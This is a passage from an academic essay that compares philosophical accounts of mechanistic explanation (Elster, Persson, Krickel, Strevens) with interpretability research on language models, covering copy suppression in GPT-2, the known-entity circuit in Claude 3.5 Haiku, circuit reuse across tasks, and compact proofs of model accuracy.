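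The atoms raise what she calls the stop problem. Mechanists think that opening a black box to reveal its parts improves an explanation, so it is unclear why they should not open the parts too, and continue down to fundamental physics. Strevens's method excludes most facts about individual atoms because they make no difference to whether the neuron releases neurotransmitters. It is less obvious that his method excludes the quarter-neurons, because the release also follows from a description of how each quarter affects the next.

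Her charge applies to the choice of contexts as well as parts. The figures don't require researchers to divide the 1,000 people by office. Researchers could divide the staff of office A further, by department or by age, until no exceptions remained. If they sought only determinacy, they would always choose a finer division, so they need some other reason to stop. Hitchcock and Woodward supply part of that reason, which is that each new division should mark something the reaction depends on.

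### Explaining kinds of events

Scientists often want to explain a kind of event rather than a particular one. Krickel, in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, asks how regular a mechanism must be to provide such an explanation. Biologists explain neurotransmitter release by the textbook mechanism, although it fails more often than it succeeds. They explain cancer by DNA damage and abnormal cell growth, although these processes usually do not lead to cancer. Krickel rejects any fixed minimum success rate as arbitrary, because it would be odd if a mechanism that worked 51% of the time explained its effect and one that worked 50% of the time did not.

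Her solution is comparative. A type of mechanism A explains a type of phenomenon B if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A produces B more often than it produces any other type of phenomenon (*comparative regularity*).
- A produces B more often than any other type of mechanism does (*comparative reverse regularity*).

The cancer mechanism doesn't meet the first condition, because it more often produces hidden cancers that never develop into the disease. It does meet the second, because no other mechanism produces the disease more often.

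If the same process follows every gift and causes all the resentment, it meets the first condition across the five offices, because 600 people become resentful and at most 400 react in any other single way. Krickel would therefore accept the process as an explanation of resentment before anybody knows why the offices differ, much as Elster wanted. In office D only 15 people are resentful, so the process would fail the first condition there if the other 185 were all grateful. It could still explain the resentment of those 15 under the second condition, provided that no other process produced resentment more often in that office.

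The comparison depends on how researchers classify the outcomes. If they divided the reactions of the other 185 people into 14 types, with no more than 14 people in each, resentment would become the most common reaction in office D even though nobody's feelings had changed. Krickel acknowledges that her account needs a theory of how to classify mechanisms and phenomena, which she leaves for further work. She suggests that researchers look for differences in context when one mechanism has two effects. For instance, the mechanism responsible for normal DNA copying can also copy DNA again when it should not, but only in abnormal surroundings. If a single mechanism makes gifts cause resentment in some offices and gratitude in others, it can explain both reactions, and the differences between the offices show when to expect each.

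Scope matters more for such questions than for the ones Hitchcock and Woodward consider. They are right that a good explanation of office A is no worse for leaving out office B. But if somebody asks why employees in general resent expensive gifts, the finding about office A is only part of the answer, however deep it is. The researchers would still have to show that the same thing happens in offices B and C.

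## Whether explanations of neural networks face the same dilemma

Interpretability researchers, like the researchers in the gift example, often have both a broad pattern, such as copying competing with recall, and a definite finding about one setting, such as one small model and one prompt design. No published work seems to have applied Persson's argument to neural networks, so the comparison here is an inference from the two literatures. It relies on two well-studied cases that resemble Elster's type B and type A mechanisms.

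### Copying against recall

Ortu and colleagues built 10,000 "Redefine" prompts like the one about the iPhone, using a dataset that pairs true statements with plausible false ones. They meant to include only facts that the model completes correctly when nothing contradicts them. In GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters, the false word scored higher than the true one in 96% of prompts. In the much larger Pythia 6.9B, the true word scored higher in 30%.

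Ortu and colleagues don't use Elster's categories, but the case has the structure of type B, with one causal chain favouring "Google" and another favouring "Apple". The result depends on the difference

Δ = logit("Google") − logit("Apple"),

and, as with the swimmers' *c* − *s*, knowing that both chains are active does not tell anyone whether Δ is positive. Unlike gratitude and resentment, though, the contributions to Δ simply add up, so researchers can estimate how much comes from each block and each attention head.

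In GPT-2, most of Δ builds up after the fifth layer, and the attention blocks contribute more to it than the MLPs. Several heads favour the false word, but two heads in the last two layers supply about 70% of the total contribution against it. When Ortu and colleagues disabled both, the true word won 0.65% of the time, down from 4.13%. When they instead multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, changing only two of the model's 33,264 attention values, the true word won about half the time.

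The two heads favour "Apple" mainly by lowering the logit of "Google", and do little to raise the logit of "Apple". So the mechanism opposing copying here is mainly copy suppression, not recall. A later result from Dotsinski and colleagues supports this. They rephrased the second sentence of 4,329 prompts as a question and strengthened the same two heads. The model then gave the false word on only 175 prompts, but on more than 1,300 it gave a word that was neither the false one nor the true one. Persson had similarly foreseen that closer study of the swimmers might change the account of what the two causes do, as well as settle their net effect.

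Researchers now nearly know the net effect in GPT-2 for prompts that begin with "Redefine". Dotsinski and colleagues found that, even without a contradiction, GPT-2 gave the true word as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the original 10,000 facts. After they rebuilt the dataset to exclude such failures, the true word won in 5% of prompts. This leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty, the same as for the invented finding about office A. Ortu and colleagues can explain some of the exceptions, because the true word wins more often when the two words are similar in meaning.

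But when the second sentence is a question, the true word prevails in 49.8% of prompts, and the uncertainty rises to one bit. The finding about "Redefine" prompts is therefore not a law about prompts that contradict a learned fact. It also does not describe an Elsterian mechanism, if a 95% success rate is close enough to a known net effect. On Persson's reading of Elster, researchers could explain why GPT-2 printed "Google" when they knew only that two mechanisms compete, but lost that explanation once they learned which parts of the network determine the outcome.

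### A default that familiar names suppress

The type A case comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It answered "Basketball" when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when they asked about Michael Batkin, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. They traced both answers with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt and give only a partial picture of the model.

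1. Any conversation between a user and the assistant activates "can't answer" features, which favour an apology.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming some sport. For Batkin, the features favouring an apology outweigh them.
4. "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known answer" and "known entity" features.
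5. These inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model names a sport.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features in the prompt about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the prompt about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

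Someone who knows only that models sometimes answer questions about people and sometimes decline to is in the same position as Elster with the alcoholic's child. The circuit suggests that familiarity with a name triggers an answer, but a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer once the researchers substantially inhibited them.

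The account leaves out how active these features must be before the model answers, and what makes a name familiar enough to activate them. Some experimental results also didn't fit it. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to change features by much more than their natural activity to get an interesting effect. They concluded that they had captured "only a part of the story".

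The case also shows that whether a mechanism belongs to Elster's type A or type B can depend on the level of description. A user sees one of two reactions, as in type A. Inside the network, the prompt about Batkin activates both features favouring an apology and features favouring a sport, which looks more like type B. Elster's own examples may be similar, since a child of alcoholics could feel drawn to drink and repelled by it at the same time.

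### What later work says about the trigger

Studies of other models have made the trigger less certain. In Gemma 2, a small model from Google, Ferrando and colleagues had found one feature that is active for known entities and another for unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities. But they had added a quantity about twice the size of the whole residual stream, so the result may not reflect what happens in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the test with natural values. They took a feature's value from a question about an unknown entity, copied it into a matching question about a known one, and measured

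share carried = (rise in abstention after copying) / (natural difference in abstention between the two questions).

A share of 1 would mean that the feature reproduces the whole difference, but the published features reproduced only a small part of it. Che and Li then tried a broader signal, the average difference between the model's activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal in had a strong effect, while removing it had a weak one. In Gemma, removing it had a stronger effect than copying it in. The signal could still play a part even when removing it has a weak effect, because other components may carry the same information.

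A network can also distinguish real entities from invented ones without acting on the difference. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares questions about real places with questions about invented ones, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. At one late layer, an internal signal separated the two groups 6.9 times as widely as a random direction did on average. Yet that signal lowered the scores of words such as "fictional" and raised the score of "The", which typically opens a made-up answer.

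The default may differ in other models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 147 of them. All 147 concerned events after the model's training data ended, and nearly every question about such events mentioned a year. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure older questions wrong but refused none of them. Kazei infers that this model answers by default, whereas Haiku and Gemma 2 decline by default, and that a cue about dates apparently triggers refusal. The inference is tentative because the evidence comes from one set of questions, many of them written to provoke refusals.

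Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations towards refusal on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a moderate strength, 97% of the new answers began like refusals, typically with "As", but only 30% ended up as refusals. The intervention therefore helps explain the opening word better than it explains the refusal.

Training experiments suggest that a single trigger may not cover every case, even within one model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts false answers into two classes. In one class, the model's internal states form a distinct cluster, and in the other they vary with the subject of the question. A LLaMA model trained to refuse 1,000 questions from the clustered class refused 82% of new questions from that class but only 28% from the other.

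Suppose researchers discover exactly how active the "known answer" features must be before Haiku answers. They could then say, "In Haiku, if these features exceed this level, the model answers." The trigger in Haiku would then be known, but if Kazei is right about Qwen, the statement would not be a law about language models. Like Persson's local findings, it would be neither a law nor an explanation with an unknown trigger.

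### The argument from full access

An obvious reply is that neural networks avoid this dilemma because anyone with a network's weights can read every number in it, repeat a run exactly, and alter any component to see what changes. Interpretability researchers can rerun the prompt about the iPhone with one attention value changed, whereas social scientists can't raise the alcoholic's child again with one event removed. On this view, whatever remains unknown about the competition between "Apple" and "Google" is just something researchers haven't worked out yet.

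This doesn't by itself refute Elster, because he denied that his mechanisms were objectively indeterminate. But full access makes it natural to treat mechanisms in networks as ontic, as Little treats social ones. The two heads that suppress copying, whose effect Ortu and colleagues measured, were in GPT-2 before anybody looked for them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build this realism into their definition of the field. They say that interpretability researchers seek explanations with four properties:

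- Model-level: they explain the network itself, as distinct from the surrounding software that chooses a word from its output or gives it tools.
- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, and not merely to useful fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: they trace the process step by step, without unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show them to be wrong.

Persson's paradox does not arise under this definition, because researchers who resolve a condition fill a gap in the causal chain without removing anything that made their explanation ontic or causal. The definition also doesn't require wide scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge an explanation's faithfulness over a stated set of inputs, so an account of GPT-2 on "Redefine" prompts could qualify even if it fails for questions.

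The unresolved pattern, "copying and recall compete, and either may prevail", fits both outcomes, so it is hard to falsify unless it also specifies which components compete. Lindsey and colleagues' account is falsifiable, and some of their experiments counted against parts of it, but it still has gaps, which makes it a sketch in Machamer and colleagues' terms. If "without gaps" were a strict requirement, few published accounts of large models would qualify, so the definition is better read as an aim than as a description of current results.

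Philosophers have reached a similar view of the field. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that mechanistic interpretability's explanations are mechanistic in Machamer and colleagues' sense. They credit Kästner and Crook with the same suggestion and cite Rabiza, another philosopher, as having explored the connection. They also draw on Kästner and Crook's idea that explaining AI to theorists takes something like the scientific method, in which researchers coordinate different experiments and refine their theories in response.

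Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. Williams and colleagues are less realist about how to divide a network into parts, and reject the search for a single true decomposition. In biology, a nerve cell's firing may be one step in a larger mechanism and also have its own mechanism, involving channels in the cell's membrane, and neither level is more real. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends partly on what the researchers want to do.

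This disagreement matters for the argument from full access because reading every weight shows what the network computes, but not whether to describe it in terms of heads, features or larger groups. A realist can say that all these descriptions refer to real causes, but still needs another reason to choose one.

### Complete computation and usable explanation

Researchers with full access to a network also have something social scientists never have, a complete computation that entails every logit. The software around the model may then choose among the likely tokens at random, but the logits are fixed. GPT-2's computation gives the right logits even for prompts nobody has tried, and for the same network with a head disabled, so it is unlike the accidental generalisation about a bald school board. Cartwright and colleagues could call it a law of a stable arrangement, since the weights stay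 fixed while people use the model.

If this counts as a covering-law explanation, interpretability researchers start with the kind of explanation Elster ranked highest, yet they think they still have nearly everything to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a paradox in which researchers know each part of the network but do not understand the whole. The measures used for the gift example show what is missing. The GPT-2 figure in the second row comes from Dotsinski and colleagues, but the comparison is an inference.

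| Explanation of "Google" | Prompts covered | Uncertainty left | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and recall compete | Any that contradict a learned fact, in many models | Up to 1 bit | One sentence |
| GPT-2 small usually copies | "Redefine" prompts in one model | 0.286 bits | One sentence |
| The complete computation | Every prompt in one model | None | 117 million parameters |

The complete computation has wide scope within its one model and leaves no uncertainty, but nobody can follow it. Someone could use it to work out correctly what GPT-2 would do if any one of its parts were different, so it should count as very deep by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard. This is a problem for the idea that invariance makes an explanation deep. Strevens's account handles this case more easily, because most of the 117 million parameters presumably make little difference to whether "Google" beats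 "Apple", and his method would remove them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of faithfulness doesn't exclude the complete computation either. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the network's own, and an exact copy of the network would match perfectly. They avoid this result by also requiring an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. They point out that a zip file also compresses data but does not obviously help anyone understand it.

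This affects what it means to resolve a condition in a network. Elster does not specify what counts as knowing a net effect. If being able to compute it is enough, copying and recall never formed an Elsterian mechanism in GPT-2, because anyone can download the weights and run the prompt. By the same standard, the familiar-name circuit in Haiku could be an Elsterian mechanism for outsiders but not for Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic has not published Haiku's weights. It would be strange for a mechanism's existence to depend on who has the weights, which is another reason to prefer Little's realism.

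Alternatively, knowing a net effect could mean having a rule short enough for a person to use. In that case, both networks contain Elsterian mechanisms even though researchers have full access to them. Persson's argument applies again once researchers find such a rule for one model and one prompt design.

A realist can answer that the short rule describes the same mechanism as the complete computation, only more coarsely, and is right that researchers lose nothing by finding it. But a rule becomes short by omitting details, so it holds only where those details make no difference. A rule for GPT-2 can ignore the wording of the second sentence as long as every prompt repeats the first sentence, but it fails once somebody asks a question instead. So there is again a gap between a complete computation that is too long to use and short rules that may each cover only a few kinds of prompt. Unlike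 Persson's original gap, this one doesn't depend on how anyone defines a mechanism or a law.

How short a rule can be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote what they call Dmitry's Koan, which says that a network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision". A rule that is right 95% of the time may be enough for someone who wants to make GPT-2 copy less often, but someone who has to guarantee the behaviour of a critical system would regard the other 5% as unexplained. So even if mechanisms are ontic, whether researchers have resolved one depends partly on what they need to know.

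Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field relies on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises to new data. The evidence from Haiku is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found features that serve the same purpose in several languages, and addition features that are also active outside arithmetic problems, so some short accounts may cover many prompts. But their most consistent finding was the model's complexity, and they think that describing its mechanisms faithfully may require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If the conjecture is false for some behaviour, researchers will have the complete computation and perhaps a collection of local explanations, but no account of it that is both general and short enough to understand.

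## How far circuits hold across prompts and models

Chuang replied to Persson that a mechanism can remain general even when researchers explain one of its instances in full. This defence works for language models only if the parts that produce an answer to one kind of prompt do similar work elsewhere. Researchers can check this by taking a known circuit and changing the prompt, the task or the model.

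### The circuit for indirect objects

Much of the evidence concerns one early circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher 99.3% of the time.

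A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads record the same thing by another route, with help from previous token heads.
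2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this record and make the name mover heads attend less to "John".
3. The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

There are two more classes of heads. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of any name they attend to. Backup name mover heads normally do not supply the answer, but they take over if researchers disable the regular name movers. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular ones, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

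They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another along chosen routes. They then tested the circuit in three ways. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, and C the circuit alone, with the activations of all other heads replaced by their averages.

- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M). The circuit produced 87% of the model's logit difference.
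- Completeness: the circuit and the model should still behave alike after researchers disable the same set of heads K in both. So |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.
- Minimality: every head should make a difference, at least once researchers have disabled some of the others. All 26 did, although for some the difference was small.

Wang and colleagues couldn't test every possible set K because there are too many. The circuit did well with random sets and with whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the sets on which it would do worst, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also found that a simpler circuit, without the negative and backup heads, was about as faithful as the full one. High faithfulness therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers have found every head involved.

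The circuit is also narrow in scope, since it explains only why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". On average, the model gave the right name a probability of only 49%, which left 51% for other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such prompts right, well below 99.3%. The gap may come from stricter scoring, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word above both.

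### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This result supports the explanation, but ruling out repeated names would leave no answer when both repeat, and the model still preferred the correct name in about three-quarters of the prompts where both did.

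Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how it does this. They wrote three sets of 200 prompts. "John" appears twice in every prompt, while "Mary" appears once in the first set, twice in the second and three times in the third. The table gives the average logit differences.

| Times "Mary" appears | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
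|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

A logit difference of *d* means odds of e^*d*:1 in favour of "Mary" over "John", so the model's odds fell from about 33:1 to 8:1 and then to 3:1. The original circuit's performance hardly dropped, and on the new prompts it did much better than the model it was meant to explain.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way circuits are tested. Researchers run a circuit alone by cutting every connection outside it. Some of the cut connections, which are not needed for the original prompts, carry information about a repeated "Mary" to the duplicate token heads. Without them, the circuit can detect only the repeated "John", which is always the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject, and note that the whole model does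 not solve the prompts this way.

They then looked for the circuits the model uses on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and no new ones, but had to add 10 connections to the original 110 for prompts with two Marys and 20 for prompts with three. The extended circuits reproduced a little over three-quarters of the model's logit difference.

The heads kept their functions, but "cross out repeated names" wrongly describes what they do together. When both names repeat, the inhibition heads receive signals about both. This fits Elster's type B, since one chain of causes counts against "John" and another against "Mary". The order of the names affects the balance. The model does better when the right name comes first, and one early head attends mainly to whichever name appears first.

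This result supports Chuang's view. "GPT-2 small suppresses repeated names" covers both the old prompts and the new ones, and the account of the old prompts describes the special case in which only one name repeats. The general pattern also helps to explain a settled case, which Persson denied, because researchers can infer from it that the model would have given "Mary" a lower probability if that name had been repeated too. But the pattern is less definite than the original three steps, because researchers cannot use it to predict which name the model will favour when both repeat. All this evidence comes from one model and one family of sentences.

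### Another task and a larger model

If a model used a separate circuit for every task, a complete set of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the model also uses the name circuit for a second task. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small performs poorly on the second task.

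Merullo and colleagues first looked for the name circuit in the larger model and found all its components, with minor differences. Wang and colleagues had looked briefly at the same model and suspected that its behaviour was more complex, because some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the names. The one notable change Merullo and colleagues found was in the negative heads. Those in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, whereas the larger model has a single negative head, which attends only to the wrong name and contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

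In their second task, Colored Objects, the prompt gives a solved example, describes three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them, such as the pencil. The model always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. It used duplicate token and induction heads to detect that "pencil" occurs twice. Heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers carried information about the question to the end of the prompt, where mover heads copied a colour. The model used the repetition to identify what to copy, whereas in the name task it used repetition to identify what to avoid.

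Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap, so the percentage depends partly on the cutoff they chose. But in GPT-2 small, the circuit that other researchers found for a "greater than" task shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

Merullo and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the model. The three inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and did not help. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name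 circuit.

The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so they had not found a way for the model to solve the task unaided. But they showed that the inhibition heads steer the mover heads the same way for colours as for names. This makes the mechanism portable in Falleti and Lynch's sense, and it let researchers use a circuit they had studied on one task to predict the effect of an intervention on another.

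The negative heads may be another example of reuse. They may well be the two heads that Ortu and colleagues later found to suppress copying in prompts about the iPhone, since both sets are in the last two layers of GPT-2 small.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also provides evidence of partial reuse. It selected a set of heads using prompts written in symbols and tested them on prompts in ordinary language, where they still had some of the expected effect. However, both kinds of prompt asked for a yes or a no, so the heads may have helped to produce the answer rather than to weigh the evidence for it. The paper warns against presuming either reuse or failure in a new setting, and the earlier results support the same caution.

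### Graphs of a single prompt

Wang and colleagues explained a model's average behaviour over many prompts of the same design. An attribution graph, the tool used to find the familiar-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes what happens on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a component that approximates the output of the model's MLP blocks using features that are easier to interpret.
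2. They run the prompt and record which features are active.
3. They hold two things fixed at their values for that prompt. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, these are the attention patterns and the numbers by which the model divides its activations to normalise them.
4. They add error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
5. They calculate the direct effect of each token, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the logits.

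Because of the third step, the effects simply add up. Apart from a constant, the input to a feature *t* is

input to *t* = sum over all sources *s* of (activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*),

so each term in the sum is one source's contribution.

A graph built with fixed attention patterns does not explain why heads attend where they do. In the sentence about the store, the inhibition heads work by changing which name the mover heads attend to. A graph of that sentence could show "Mary" reaching the output, but it would not explain why the mover heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John", which the name circuit does explain.

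Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they test by perturbing features in the model itself. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present come from these successes.

Before researchers can turn one graph into a claim about the model, they have to confirm by intervention that the features in the graph affect the answer to that prompt. Then they have to trace or perturb other prompts, chosen without knowing whether the graphs will be readable, and report how many do not fit the claim. Suppose they traced 100 prompts, could read 25 of the graphs, and found the same mechanism in all 25. They could not tell from the graphs whether that mechanism operates on all 100 prompts or only on those 25.

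Comparing graphs can still support a wider claim. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same prompt in three languages and found similar circuits. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, calls this a hint of "an intriguing level of generalization". Other researchers can make such comparisons on models with public weights, using the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

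### Several explanations of the same network

All these comparisons assume that researchers can tell which circuit a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

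Researchers tried two interpretability strategies. One is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the whole job alone, and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each could be read as a combination of logical operations in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The other strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might be running. XOR has more than one algorithm, including these two:

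- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The test is to change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching these two algorithms to the network that passed every time, including matches for both algorithms.

The counts include cases where the same algorithm appears in different neurons. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm could ignore those differences, but would still have to choose between two algorithms that both pass.

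The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. The problem shrank when a network had to learn several functions at once, at least up to four. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more, so it is hard to say which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

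A milder version of this problem has appeared in GPT-2 small, where a simpler name circuit was about as faithful as the full one. If several circuits pass the same tests, researchers who find different circuits in two models can't conclude that the models work differently, because each model may contain both. Finding the same circuit twice is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism if the tests would have accepted many others.

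Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers should accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network, or adopt stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. The first option would suit Williams and colleagues, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would need something like the second because they believe in one ideal explanation. In the experiments, preferring the smallest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation. Interventions like the one on the colour task can help because they test a circuit on cases that were not used to find it.

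### What can carry over between models

Many interpretability researchers hope for what Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits occur across tasks and models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "similar" can mean several things. He lists five respects in which a finding about one model might hold for another:

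- Function: components in both models do the same job.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to similar regions or structures among the weights or activations.

The name circuit carries over from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Medium in function and in how its parts relate, since inhibition heads steer mover heads in both models. Their positions match less exactly. Counting layers from zero, the inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small and layers 12 and 13 of GPT-2 Medium.

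Trott tested position and development on a simpler component, a "1-back" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. If A(*i*, *j*) is the attention that a head gives from token *i* to token *j*, its score for a sentence of *n* tokens is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1).

He measured this at 16 stages of training in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

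The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all of them, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position was much less consistent, and even among the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. A researcher who had studied one model could therefore have predicted when such heads would appear in another, but not reliably where. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so he did not show that they affect the models' predictions in the same way.

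Trott's results count against the idea that definite findings about networks are always local. The finding that these heads appear after about 2 billion tokens holds for all 36 Pythia models, although the equally definite claim that they are in layer 3 fails in many of them. Trott also reports more complex cases, in which Tigges and colleagues found that several circuits develop along similar lines in Pythia models of different sizes, and Zhang and colleagues found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages. Trott thinks induction heads are especially promising because they match across models in every respect on his list except configuration, for which he cites no evidence. They also help to predict the next token, which every language model has to do.

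This gives Chuang general patterns that hold up under local study, at least for simple components, but it doesn't guarantee one for every behaviour. Trott notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, since companies and researchers build them for their own purposes, and most developers don't release versions trained with different seeds. We can therefore infer little from GPT-2 and Pythia about how often a circuit will recur in a large commercial model.

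Trott considers the objection that researchers may not need to generalise if automated tools can find the circuits in each new model. Like the list of five offices, the resulting descriptions would be accurate but wouldn't help researchers predict the next case. Trott hopes instead for a theory that links a model's design to the mechanisms it develops. Like the rule about repaying gifts, it would apply to a model nobody had examined, provided that researchers knew its size, architecture and training data.

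## What a more general explanation costs in accuracy

A short explanation of a network omits most of its parameters, and any of them may matter for some input. Researchers have tried to measure the resulting loss of accuracy. Some ask how much of a network's performance they can prove from a short explanation of how it works. Others count the inputs for which a simple algorithm describes the network's internal steps, or simplify the network and look for inputs on which its behaviour changes.

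### Proving how accurate a network is

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

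The team first found that the head attends more to larger numbers, and that increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output. This explanation is short and covers nearly every input.

They then asked how much accuracy they could guarantee with its help. A *compact proof* combines a calculation on the network's weights with a general argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy:

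C(weights) ≤ accuracy.

The result is therefore a guaranteed lower bound. Nearly all of the proof's length is in the calculation, which Gross and colleagues measure in arithmetic operations. They compared many ways of doing it, including these three:

1. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. It needs no understanding of the mechanism.
2. The cubic proof separates the network into three paths: one that determines where the head attends, one that determines what it copies, and one that bypasses the head. Given how these paths combine, the network must be right about an input if it is right about certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, not its fourth power.
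3. The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention rises with the size of a number. It groups together all the numbers well below the largest, and assumes that the network handles each as badly as the worst of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

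The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points.

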